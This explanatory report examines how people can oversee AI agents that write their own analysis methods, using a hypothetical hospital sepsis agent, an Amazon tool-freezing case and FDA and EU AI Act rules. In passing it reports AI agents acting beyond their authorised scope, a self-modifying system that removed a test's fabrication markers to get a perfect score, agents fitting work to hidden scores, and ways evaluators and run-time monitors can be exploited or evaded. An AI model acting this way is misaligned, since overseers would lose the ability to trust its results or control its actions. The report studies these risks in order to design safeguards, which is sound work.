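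A plan can also be too vague. An instruction to "handle missing values appropriately" still leaves the choice of method to the agent. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a template for related research in which the agents are the subjects. Researchers must disclose how many prompts and which models they tried in pilot runs, and state in advance how they will treat refused or malformed responses. A plan can be too rigid as well. If the laboratory changes its units halfway through the second set of records, following the plan exactly will produce meaningless results. The agent should then stop and propose a change, and the group should report the changed analysis as exploratory.

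Hidden data can help even without a written plan. According to Ang and colleagues, Agentomics, an agent that builds biomedical prediction models, works in a restricted environment without access to the test labels. But if an agent may submit 200 programs and see each score, it can gradually fit its work to the hidden records without opening them. The group running the test therefore has to limit how many scores it returns. For public genomics benchmarks, *Agentic genomics* (Corpas, Guio and Fatumo, 2026) recommends holding back part of the data until developers submit a system for evaluation, and changing the contents periodically. A simpler mistake can also spoil hidden data, such as putting one of a patient's two hospital admissions in the hidden data and the other in the data the agent can see.

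### Isolation and approval

In an isolated environment, the sepsis agent would work on a copy of the records, with no internet access and no passwords to other hospital systems. Ang and colleagues want developers to name specific controls, such as lists of permitted commands, read-only storage and separate credentials, because users learn very little from hearing that a system is "secure". Running the agent on the hospital's own computers isn't enough, since it may still have access to more files than it needs.

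Isolation makes the agent less capable. Without internet access, it can't install a missing package or look up a current medical guideline, and it may rely on outdated information. The hospital can reduce this problem by storing approved copies of common packages and references inside the environment, but someone has to keep them up to date.

In 2026, agents from several AI laboratories acted outside their authorised scope, so an instruction in a prompt is a weaker limit than a control outside the model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting AI models at run time and found that fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial products. They are adequate only if the organisation running the model cooperates and its users have limited means to attack it. None would hold against a state that ran the model itself and wanted to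 evade them. Ansari rated the mechanisms himself, and a second rater who checked seven of the ratings agreed exactly on five.

The agent also must not be able to alter the mechanisms that check it. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) describes a case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that modifies its own code. One version got a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by removing the markers that the test used to detect such fabrications.

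People can require approval for steps that the system sometimes has good reason to take, such as excluding patients. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that each approval request include what is at stake, a question the reviewer can answer in one line, the options with a recommendation, and the reason the system can't decide. The reviewer needs the power to reject the work, ask for more evidence or narrow the task, because without it she is accountable for something she does not control.

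The main drawback of requiring approval is the time it takes the reviewer. If the agent makes 500 runs a month and asks for approval twice in each, at ten minutes per request, the reviews will take 167 hours, about one full-time job. So many requests would also risk approval fatigue. Ang and colleagues suggest checking again only after a scientifically important change, and measuring how many errors reviewers find at each approval point so that the hospital can simplify the points where they find none.

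Approval can also go out of date. Suppose the statistician is asked to approve a rule that excludes 310 patients, but before she answers, the agent loads a newer file in which the same rule excludes 520. Her approval should apply only to the version of the code and data that she saw.

Besides accepting an analysis or stopping it, a reviewer can sometimes let the work continue but allow the system to make only a weaker claim, as Ang and colleagues describe. For example, if a marker predicts sepsis in one hospital's records but nobody has tested it elsewhere, researchers can report the association without recommending that doctors act on it.

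### Records that let people go back

People can undo a run using the same records an overseer needs to understand it, provided the records identify the exact versions of the code, data and software. For important choices, Ang and colleagues suggest a short decision record listing the alternatives considered, the reason for the choice, the person who approved it and the results it affects. Corpas and colleagues say a system should also be able to replay its logged decisions in the same order, because asking the language model to choose again could produce a different analysis. Saved copies of patient data take up storage, and each one must also be protected.

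People also need a way to undo additions to a tool library. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares such libraries to a ratchet, because a dangerous tool that proves useful stays available to every later version of the system. Tools that are safe on their own can also become dangerous in combination. Test-Time Tool Evolution prunes rarely used functions, but this would not remove a faulty function that is used often.

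Restoring last month's library removes a bad routine, but also every good one saved since. It doesn't correct finished studies, so the hospital needs a list of the runs that used the bad routine so it can repeat them.

When people undo a system's changes, it may not be clear how far back to go. *HarnessX* (2026) describes a system that edits the software around a language model and saves a restore point for every edit. It rejects an edit if the model then fails, in two attempts, a task it had solved before. In one experiment, five similar edits passed this check while their side effects built up unnoticed, and the sixth caused a visible 14% drop in performance. No single edit had broken the rule, and undoing only the sixth would have left the earlier five in place.

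### Freezing the steps that recur

Many steps in an analysis recur, so people can review a method for each one once and reuse it. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon did this in a fulfilment centre, a warehouse that packs and ships orders. An agent there diagnoses alarms on the dock where packages leave the building. It follows a written procedure with 44 decision points, such as whether a robot's error rate has crossed a threshold, and 19 possible actions, including equipment shutdowns and staffing changes.

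In the original version, the agent worked through three to ten decision points per alarm, and a second agent wrote new code for each one. Although the procedure was the same every time, the code varied. Sometimes the code used a similar but incorrect measure, and sometimes the second agent reached the right answer but reported it wrongly.

The engineers then had a stronger language model write one tool for each decision point in advance. The model received the text of the procedure and records of an agent working through three example cases with real data. It tested each tool on 100 to 200 cases with known answers and revised it up to three times. A finished tool passed only if it got every case right in a separate test set. The pass rate was 76% when the model had only the text, and 94.5% when it also had the example records and could revise its tools. In the library that Amazon put into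 use, 42 of the 44 tools passed, and the other two probably fail only on a few unusual cases.

Kujanpää and colleagues compared the two approaches on 1,500 historical alarms, using two smaller models to run the agent:

| Model running the agent | Errors with newly written code | Errors with frozen tools | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 2.8% | 1.8% | 36% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 1.7% | 0.8% | 53% |

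The 53% reduction in errors, from 26 to 11, amounts to about one fewer error per hundred alarms. Chance would not readily explain either reduction. In production, the median time to handle an alarm fell by 42% with Qwen3 32B. The tools saved nearly 8,800 tokens per alarm, so they recovered the roughly 800,000 tokens used to write the whole library after about 90 alarms. A larger model wrote the library, and its tokens probably cost more, but the system has since handled over 5,000 alarms.

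If a tool is missing or stops with an error, the agent goes back to writing new code for that decision point and keeps using the other tools. The engineers prepared it for this by removing tools at random during training. With every tool disabled, it was 96.9% accurate, about the same as an agent trained without tools (97.2%). However, a tool that returns a wrong answer without an error won't trigger the fallback.

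Amazon found three hidden problems in its data after freezing the tools. In one, a data source switched from percentages to decimals without notice, so 75 became 0.75. A tool that checks whether a value exceeds 50 would return "no" every time. A monitoring agent detected the shift because the same code had produced the earlier values. In another case, a field had a different format in production than in testing. Newly written code had adapted to the difference without reporting it, while the frozen tool stopped with an error that engineers could trace.

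After a new version of a tool passes its tests and a manual review, people decide whether to put it into use. The review matters because a tool can do better on its tests while moving away from the procedure. One decision point required a five-minute average for each part of a conveyor belt. The first version of its tool was almost correct, but failed six test cases because it excluded the boundary of the time window. A later revision failed fewer cases but no longer followed the procedure, because it averaged over ten minutes. In a separate experiment with Claude Opus 4.6, adding test cases and clarifying the procedure's wording raised the share of tools that passed from 94.5% to 99.9%.

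These results come from Amazon's own evaluation of one application that had a written procedure and thousands of cases with known answers. The hospital could freeze similar steps, such as joining files, dating the onset of sepsis and handling values below the detection limit. The hospital has less reason to expect the same benefit when the agent decides which covariates to adjust for, because nobody has a set of cases with known answers for that decision.

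### Ten scattered errors or one shared fault

Suppose the sepsis agent handles values below the detection limit in 500 runs a month. If it writes new code each time and gets 2% of the runs wrong, about 10 runs a month will contain an error. Freezing a correct routine would prevent those errors. But if the frozen routine has an undetected fault, all 500 runs could be wrong.

Let q be the probability that the frozen routine has such a fault. The expected number of bad runs is 500q, so freezing gives fewer bad runs on average if q is below 2%. At 2%, both approaches average 10 bad runs a month, but the frozen routine has a 98% chance of producing none and a 2% chance of producing 500. A shared fault may also push many studies in the same direction, and researchers could mistake the agreement for confirmation.

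On the other hand, a shared fault is easier to find and repair. If the statistician checks 25 runs a month, her chance of seeing at least one of the scattered errors is

1 − 0.98²⁵ ≈ 40%

and correcting that error repairs one run. If all 500 runs share a fault, it is in every run she checks, and correcting the routine and running the analyses again repairs them all. This advantage disappears if she shares the mistaken assumption behind the code. A statistician who believes that "below the detection limit" means zero could read all 25 runs and approve them.

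Freezing makes careful review before release more valuable, because one review covers every later run. The hospital can also limit the damage by running a new version alongside the old one before relying on it. Amazon does this with new versions of its whole agent. The new version processes live alarms, but its output has no effect, and people review any disagreement with the version in use.

### Registries of reviewed skills

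Genomics researchers are building shared registries of skills. Corpas and colleagues want each skill to have a version number and its own tests. A biologist who has spent years adapting an analysis to one population can package that knowledge as a skill for other researchers. A registry can also make prespecification easier to enforce. Researchers can register a sequence of skills with fixed settings, and software can detect any difference between that sequence and the one the agent ran.

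Corpas and colleagues propose three levels of validation. Research-grade skills need basic tests, including tests with empty and malformed files, and a researcher who reviews every output. Benchmarked skills must also perform well on public reference data and have their known failures documented. Clinical-grade skills need validation at several independent sites, fixed software versions, a full audit trail and regulatory review. A platform should prevent an agent from using a research-grade skill in patient care unless someone explicitly overrides the restriction.

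Corpas and colleagues applied these levels to four systems, including AutoBA, and rated all four research grade, though two were approaching the benchmarked level. None had published the multi-site evidence that clinical grade requires. The comparison relied on the developers' own publications, so a system's rating could rise as its developers release more evidence.

One of the four, the open library ClawBio, shows why these tests matter. An outside computational biologist found that when one of its skills received an empty file, it returned "all-normal" results with recommended doses for 51 drugs. In June 2026, Corpas and colleagues gave the current version three files without usable genetic data, and it stopped with an error each time. Corpas created and maintains ClawBio, and three files are a small test, but anyone can inspect the library and repeat the test.

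Reviewing each skill does not validate every combination of skills. Corpas and colleagues warn that an agent could link two tools that use different versions of the human reference genome, so the same coordinate would refer to a different place in each. The output would have the right format but make no biological sense. A registry also limits the agent to methods that people have contributed. Corpas and colleagues accept this limit. Their definition of agentic genomics excludes agents that write code from scratch, although AutoBA, one of their four examples, generates its own code. The hospital could allow new code during exploration and require reviewed skills for the confirmatory analysis.

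### Overseers that adapt

Reviewed skills and fixed checks can't guard against every new kind of mistake. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) asked in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* whether people can control the creativity of open-ended systems both productively and predictably. Sheth and colleagues propose an overseer that also adapts, learning to assess new kinds of product as they appear and adjusting how uncertain it must be before it raises an alarm. They also suggest using inexpensive monitors to screen everything and pass doubtful cases to more capable ones, and limiting how much each product may differ from the last so that reviewers can keep up. These proposals are research directions and have not been tested as safeguards.

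*ANCHOR* (2026) partly implements this idea by attaching a separate language model to a self-evolving system. The model comments on the system's tasks, plans, reasoning and results at each step. A summary of these comments is added to the agents' instructions for the next step, so the supervision can respond to what the system has just done.

An adaptive overseer needs oversight of its own. If it flags fewer sepsis analyses in June than in March, the agent may have improved or the overseer may have become less strict. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a language model's judgments can drift when the model, its reading of the criteria or the work it evaluates changes, and that judges that act as agents can drift more severely. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of systems whose parts adapt to one another, lists exploitation of the evaluator among the ways such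 systems can fail, but offers no concrete safeguards against it.

A second adaptive overseer would have the same problem as the first. The hospital could instead test every new version of the overseer, like the verifier, on analyses that experts have already judged, and keep these hidden from both systems. If the new version misses faults that the old one caught, the statistician has reason to reject it. The hospital would need to add new cases over time.

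The group can also limit the overseer's authority. For example, it might let the overseer flag an analysis or pause a run, but require a person to approve any change that gives the agent more freedom. If the overseer became too strict, it would block useful work, and the group would soon notice. If it became too lenient, it could still miss faulty analyses, but it could not open the held-out records or give the agent access to the internet.

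## What do medical and AI rules require when the method is not fixed?

As long as the hospital group uses the sepsis agent only for research, it can largely decide which steps to freeze. Device regulators get involved when someone wants doctors to act on the output at the bedside. Medical-device rules in the United States and the European Union assume that a manufacturer can describe its product before anyone uses it, and that description is difficult to give if the product writes a new analysis for each patient.

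### Approving a product and its planned changes

Many moderate-risk devices in the US reach the market through a 510(k). In this submission, the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, as the FDA explains in an announcement about insulin-dosing software. The manufacturer has to state what the device is for and how it works, which would be easy for the statistician's script. The manufacturer generally has to apply again if it later makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

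A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) avoids some of these repeat applications. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what the risks are. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the first plans appeared in 2020, several years before Congress authorised them. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* mentions statistical analysis plans and performance targets that a revised algorithm must meet. A consultant quoted in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) compares a PCCP to writing software tests before the code, except that the tests are also approved in advance.

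Such a plan would suit the hospital's adaptive network. Suppose the manufacturer retrains it every three months and keeps the same inputs and layers. The plan could require each new version to be tested on data from 1,000 held-out patients, perform at least as well as the current version, and miss no more than 20% of sepsis cases in any age group. If a version fails, the old one stays in use. A reviewer can assess the whole plan before the first update.

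A plan is much harder to write for an agent that devises a method for one patient. The plan could in principle permit any new program that passes a test on the same 1,000 patients, which a computer could run within seconds. But the main reason to write a new method is that the patient differs from the others. If she takes a drug that affects the marker and that only one patient in 500 takes, the test set will contain about two patients like her. Even if the program is right about both, its failure rate for such patients could be as high as 78%. The reviewer would also have no calculation to assess, only a promise that the agent will write a program that passes the test.

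A PCCP could still cover other changes to the agent, such as a newer language model, a revised prompt or a new frozen tool. These changes happen on known dates, and the manufacturer can write a test for each in advance. In the notation m = f(q, x), the plan can control changes to the generator f, but it can't list the methods m that f will produce.

### The FDA asks for advice

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for comment. It is neither draft nor final guidance, and the agency leaves open whether it has the legal authority for the approaches it discusses. Rules may be a long way off. Covington notes that the FDA published a similar discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021 and the key guidance years later.

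The paper defines generative AI as models that imitate their input data to produce text, images and "other digital content" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). Program code would fit this definition, so the sepsis agent would be covered if it counted as a medical device. The FDA had already noted in an earlier summary that such products may give different outputs for the same input and may rely on models that change often.

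In the paper, the FDA acknowledges that its usual methods for testing software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not be appropriate for generative AI, according to a passage quoted by Digital Health Insights. Reviewers can usually check conventional software against a representative set of inputs with known correct outputs. With generative AI, the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test, MedTech Dive reports.

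The FDA proposes assessing the competency of agents that write their own analyses, much as medical boards assess doctors without examining them on every case they might see. The comparison is reasonable, but examiners have decades of experience with how doctors perform after passing an exam, and nobody has comparable experience with these agents.

### Two measures of risk

The FDA suggests placing each software function on a grid. One axis measures how independently the function acts, from giving information to directing a user towards an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The other measures the harm that relying on a wrong output could cause. In the paper's examples, as given by Innolitics, advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low on the grid, while advice on adjusting insulin is high, though both only provide information. Prescribing antibiotics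 without supervision for a confirmed throat infection carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

A system that shows a doctor a 30% risk of sepsis gives information, but if it tells the doctor to start antibiotics, it directs an action. Adding "use your clinical judgment" would not change that, because the FDA wants to judge the substance of the output. The potential harm is severe in both cases.

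Neither axis measures whether the method is fixed, so a fixed pipeline and a code-writing agent that give the same advice to the same doctor would start at the same point on both. The method matters only indirectly. The law firm WSGR explains that a function may carry more risk if users can't independently assess whether its output is correct. A doctor would find it harder to assess an analysis written a minute ago than one she has used for years.

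Covington points out that the paper does not specify how much evidence each part of the grid would require or how the grid relates to the existing Classes I, II and III.

### Benchmarks, then clinical confirmation

Benchmarking, which means large numbers of tests without patients, is one of two kinds of evidence the FDA would want before a device goes on sale. Manufacturers would test the finished product as hospitals will use it, because the language model's own results are little evidence of how a device with its own prompts, tools and safeguards will perform. Innolitics lists ten elements in four groups. WSGR describes the first three groups as a baseline for all such devices and the fourth as an addition for agents.

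| Group | What the FDA would test | A possible test of the bedside sepsis agent |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies, staying within the task, handling uncertainty | Present a patient who worsens over six hours and time the warning |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge, gathering information, calculation, communication | Enter a laboratory value in the wrong unit |
| Generalizability | Consistency across repeated runs, rewording and patient groups | Submit the same record ten times with the columns in a different order |
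| Agentic competencies | Planning within safety limits, recognising tool errors, stopping for human approval before irreversible steps | Make a database query fail and see whether the agent continues with an incomplete record |

The agentic tests would catch some of the most important faults in a method-generating system, such as an agent that ignores a failed query. But none of the ten elements specifically covers whether a method the device has just written is sound. An agent could use a different analysis in each of ten runs on the same record and still pass the repeated-run test if the answers agreed.

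The FDA would want manufacturers to fix the tests and pass marks in advance. The judges would have to be independent of both the manufacturer and the developer of the language model, even if a judge were itself a language model. Independence removes a conflict of interest but doesn't make a judge accurate, so someone would still have to measure the judge's errors.

The second kind of evidence, clinical confirmation, can take five forms:

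- retrospective evaluation on real patient data
- shadow deployment, in which the device runs during care but staff do not see its output
- standardised encounters with trained actors
- review of real cases by clinicians
- a prospective study, possibly a randomised trial

Not every device would need a prospective study. Shadow deployment would be especially useful for the sepsis agent, because the agent would write its methods for patients the hospital actually admits, whose records have late and missing entries, and nobody would act on its mistakes. The FDA has not settled how many cases such a test would need and asks for advice. Lenz considers benchmarking and clinical confirmation essentially what device engineers already call verification and validation, and doubts that the new names add clarity.

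### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after

The paper's most consequential question may be whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the manufacturer monitors the device more closely afterwards. The agency mentions three forms of monitoring: repeating the benchmarks on a schedule and after changes, having independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watching for drift in performance. It also asks whether software agents could supervise the device, and how to evaluate those agents.

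Innolitics strongly supports the trade, arguing that a study before sale covers one version and one test population, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. This argument is stronger for a system that generates its own methods than for a fixed pipeline, because much of what the manufacturer needs to know is about methods that do not exist at approval. However, Innolitics sells regulatory services to device makers and had lobbied for the idea since 2024, and it presents the lower cost of approval as a major benefit.

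Suppose the agent assesses 600 patients a month, writes a faulty analysis for 1% of them, and clinicians review 50 randomly chosen outputs. The monthly sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one of the six faulty analyses. On average, it would take about two and a half months for one to appear in a sample, by which time the agent would have written faulty analyses for about 15 patients.

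A correct sepsis alarm can also look false in the monitoring data. If the alarm leads a doctor to treat an infection early, the patient may never develop sepsis.

The FDA has some precedent for accepting less evidence before sale in exchange for more afterwards. Lenz says existing guidance allows data collected after sale to fill certain gaps, but in her experience the device centre has been reluctant to accept this. According to MedTech Dive, a pilot scheme called TEMPO also lets some companies collect data from real use while exempt from premarket authorisation.

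A manufacturer can also lose control of the generator if another company supplies the language model, because an update by that company could alter every method the sepsis agent later writes. In the paper, the FDA asks how manufacturers should detect such updates. It also proposes a voluntary, confidential file in which model developers would describe their training data, known failures and commitments to announce updates. Device makers could refer to this file in their own applications, but would still have to show that the finished device works. The agency recognises that model developers have little incentive to disclose this information.

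### UpDoc and the fixed clinical method

UpDoc, which helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin, combines a language model with a fixed clinical procedure. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes software that gives patients instructions based on a treatment plan set by their healthcare provider. The submission also established a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The FDA (2025) clearance letter of 23 December places the product in Class II, under a regulation originally named for lung-function calculators.

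Innolitics' summary of the file describes deterministic algorithms that calculate the insulin dose from limits chosen by the provider. A safety lock prevents an inappropriate dose increase if the patient reports new symptoms or data that do not fit the protocol. The evidence consisted of software tests, a cybersecurity assessment and usability work, and included no clinical testing. Innolitics describes the design as a conversational interface around a deterministic protocol. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* finds a similar arrangement in the company's patents, but cautions that these don't prove how the cleared product works.

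It is unclear whether UpDoc is a precedent for generative AI. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the company announced in June 2026 that it had received the first clearance for medical software using language models that talk to patients. But after the discussion paper came out, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device enabled by generative AI. Both statements could be accurate if the FDA regards the dose calculation as the device function and the conversation as a way to collect data, but neither the company nor the agency has publicly confirmed this interpretation.

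In either case, the clearance does not cover an agent that chooses how to calculate the dose. A mistake in the conversation can still cause harm, for example if the model records a patient's blood sugar as 80 instead of 180. But engineers can check the recorded values against plausible limits and test the dose rule in full.

### Responses to the paper

The FDA had received conflicting advice by the time the comment period closed on 19 October. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes in principle but asks for objective criteria and worked examples so that two reviewers would place the same device at the same point. The Chamber also fears that sharp boundaries on the grid would lead manufacturers to base their designs on the categories instead of the risks.

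The Chamber rejects broad claims of "competency" and wants the FDA to test specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care. This would avoid suggesting that a device has a doctor's general ability. Testing specific tasks would work well for a sepsis alarm, which has only one, but less well for an agent that a hospital buys to analyse whatever question comes up, because the manufacturer can't name the tasks in advance.

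Others disagree about who should monitor devices. The trade association CTA told the FDA in a letter that few established protocols exist for determining who should monitor generative AI tools and how, but it also warned against burdensome mandates. MedTech Dive reports that in an earlier consultation on AI devices, patients wanted stronger reporting after devices are sold, while device companies wanted the FDA to rely on its existing rules. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the new paper's emphasis on monitoring and told MedTech Dive that current standards are too loose.

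Senator Bill Cassidy has released a draft bill that would let the FDA evaluate software modifications on a rolling basis, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*. Rolling review could speed up decisions on new versions of the sepsis agent, but it would not help with the individual analyses, since no agency could review a new one for every patient.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

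In the European Union, a bedside sepsis device would have to meet both the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act. The AI Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if an independent body must assess the device, which is the case for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Three of the duties that follow from high-risk status matter most for a system that generates its own methods.

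The first requirement is human oversight, under Article 14. The provider must design the system so that people can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, resist automation bias, and override or stop it. A doctor can always ignore an alarm, but interpreting it is harder if the analysis behind it is new and she has ten minutes to decide on treatment.

Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works. Hospitals must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The article does not explicitly list generated code among the events to record, so a provider might log only the time and content of each alarm and not the code that produced it.

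The third duty is to carry out a new assessment after a substantial modification. This is a change after release that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43 exempts changes to systems that continue to learn, if the provider specified the changes and their effect on performance in advance. This exception is close to the American PCCP and fits the network that retrains every three months.

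It is less clear how the rule applies to the agent. If the technical documentation states that the agent writes a new analysis for each patient within certain limits, the provider could argue that a new analysis is part of the system's normal operation, not a change to the system. On this reading, the method could keep changing indefinitely while the approved system stayed the same. A regulator could reply that the description is too broad for anyone to assess compliance. The Act's text does not settle the question. A growing tool library is closer to what the exception describes, because each saved tool changes how the system behaves later.

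These high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved their start to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, The National Law Review reported that month. The later date applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Meanwhile, manufacturers still have to comply with the Medical Device Regulation, which has its own rules on testing and significant changes.

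### Stricter rules for drug factories and trials

European regulators have taken a firmer position on the manufacture of medicines. The 2025 draft of Annex 22 to the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice would allow only static, deterministic models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The FDA's definition of a locked model includes the same two properties. The draft would bar generative AI and language models from critical applications and require qualified people to check their output in other uses.

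The draft would exclude generating methods at run time, so an agent that wrote a new program to judge each batch of tablets would fail its conditions. A program that an agent wrote once could meet them if engineers then tested and froze it, because the conditions concern the model in use and not how it was developed.

ICH E9, an international guideline on drug trials adopted in 1998, calls for the trial protocol to include the main features of the statistical analysis, and for statisticians to complete the detailed plan before they learn which patients received the drug. The European Medicines Agency applied this principle, known as prespecification, to AI in a 2024 reflection paper. For pivotal trials, which decide whether a drug gets approved, the agency expects developers to lock the data processing and the models before they open the trial database. If developers make unplanned changes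 to either after seeing the unblinded data, the agency treats the result as post hoc and unsuitable as confirmatory evidence.

If an agent improvised a new method while analyzing drug trial data, the company could report the results only as exploratory, even if the method was better than the planned one. An agent could, however, help write the plan using data from earlier trials.

In earlier draft guidance, the FDA also proposed a risk-based approach to AI-generated evidence about drugs. Covington notes that the grid for generative AI devices resembles the risk matrix in that guidance.

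### From research tool to bedside device

Suppose the hospital group first uses the agent to study its 4,000 old records, and a company later wants to sell a bedside version. The rules would apply roughly as follows.

| Use | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Research on old records | No device clearance if nobody uses the output for care; privacy and research-ethics rules apply | AI Act excludes systems built and used only for research; data-protection law applies |
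| Bedside device with a frozen formula | Probably a device; the FDA can evaluate the formula | Device assessment, with the high-risk duties from August 2028 |
| Bedside device that retrains on a schedule | The same, with a PCCP for the updates | The same, with planned changes in the original assessment |
| Bedside device that writes a method for each patient | Probably a device; no settled way to show that future methods are sound | The same duties, with an open question about what counts as a modification |

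At the research stage, device law would not prevent the agent from trying all 72 specifications and reporting the most impressive one. The group itself, its ethics committee and the journals have to guard against this. The AI Act's research exclusion covers only systems developed specifically for research, so a general coding agent might not qualify. But using one to study old records for a publication is not in itself a high-risk use.

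Moving the agent to the bedside changes its intended use, even if the code stays the same. In the US, the company might argue that its product is not a medical device, because federal law excludes some software that supports clinical decisions. Among other conditions, health professionals must be able to independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. A doctor could review a short formula based on age, kidney function and the marker, but she could hardly review 200 lines of new code while a patient's blood pressure was falling, so the agent probably wouldn't qualify.

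The company would then need to find a comparable device already on the market or use the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk device. Innolitics expects that an agent could obtain clearance in 2026 for a bounded function under supervision. The more the sepsis agent can change its own analysis, the harder it will be to show that its function is bounded.

The easiest route in both jurisdictions would be to use the agent only in the research stage. It could search the old records for a good formula, which the statistician could review and freeze. The company could then test the formula on new patients and submit it for approval. Patients would lose any benefit of an analysis tailored to them, but nobody has yet shown that such a benefit exists for sepsis.
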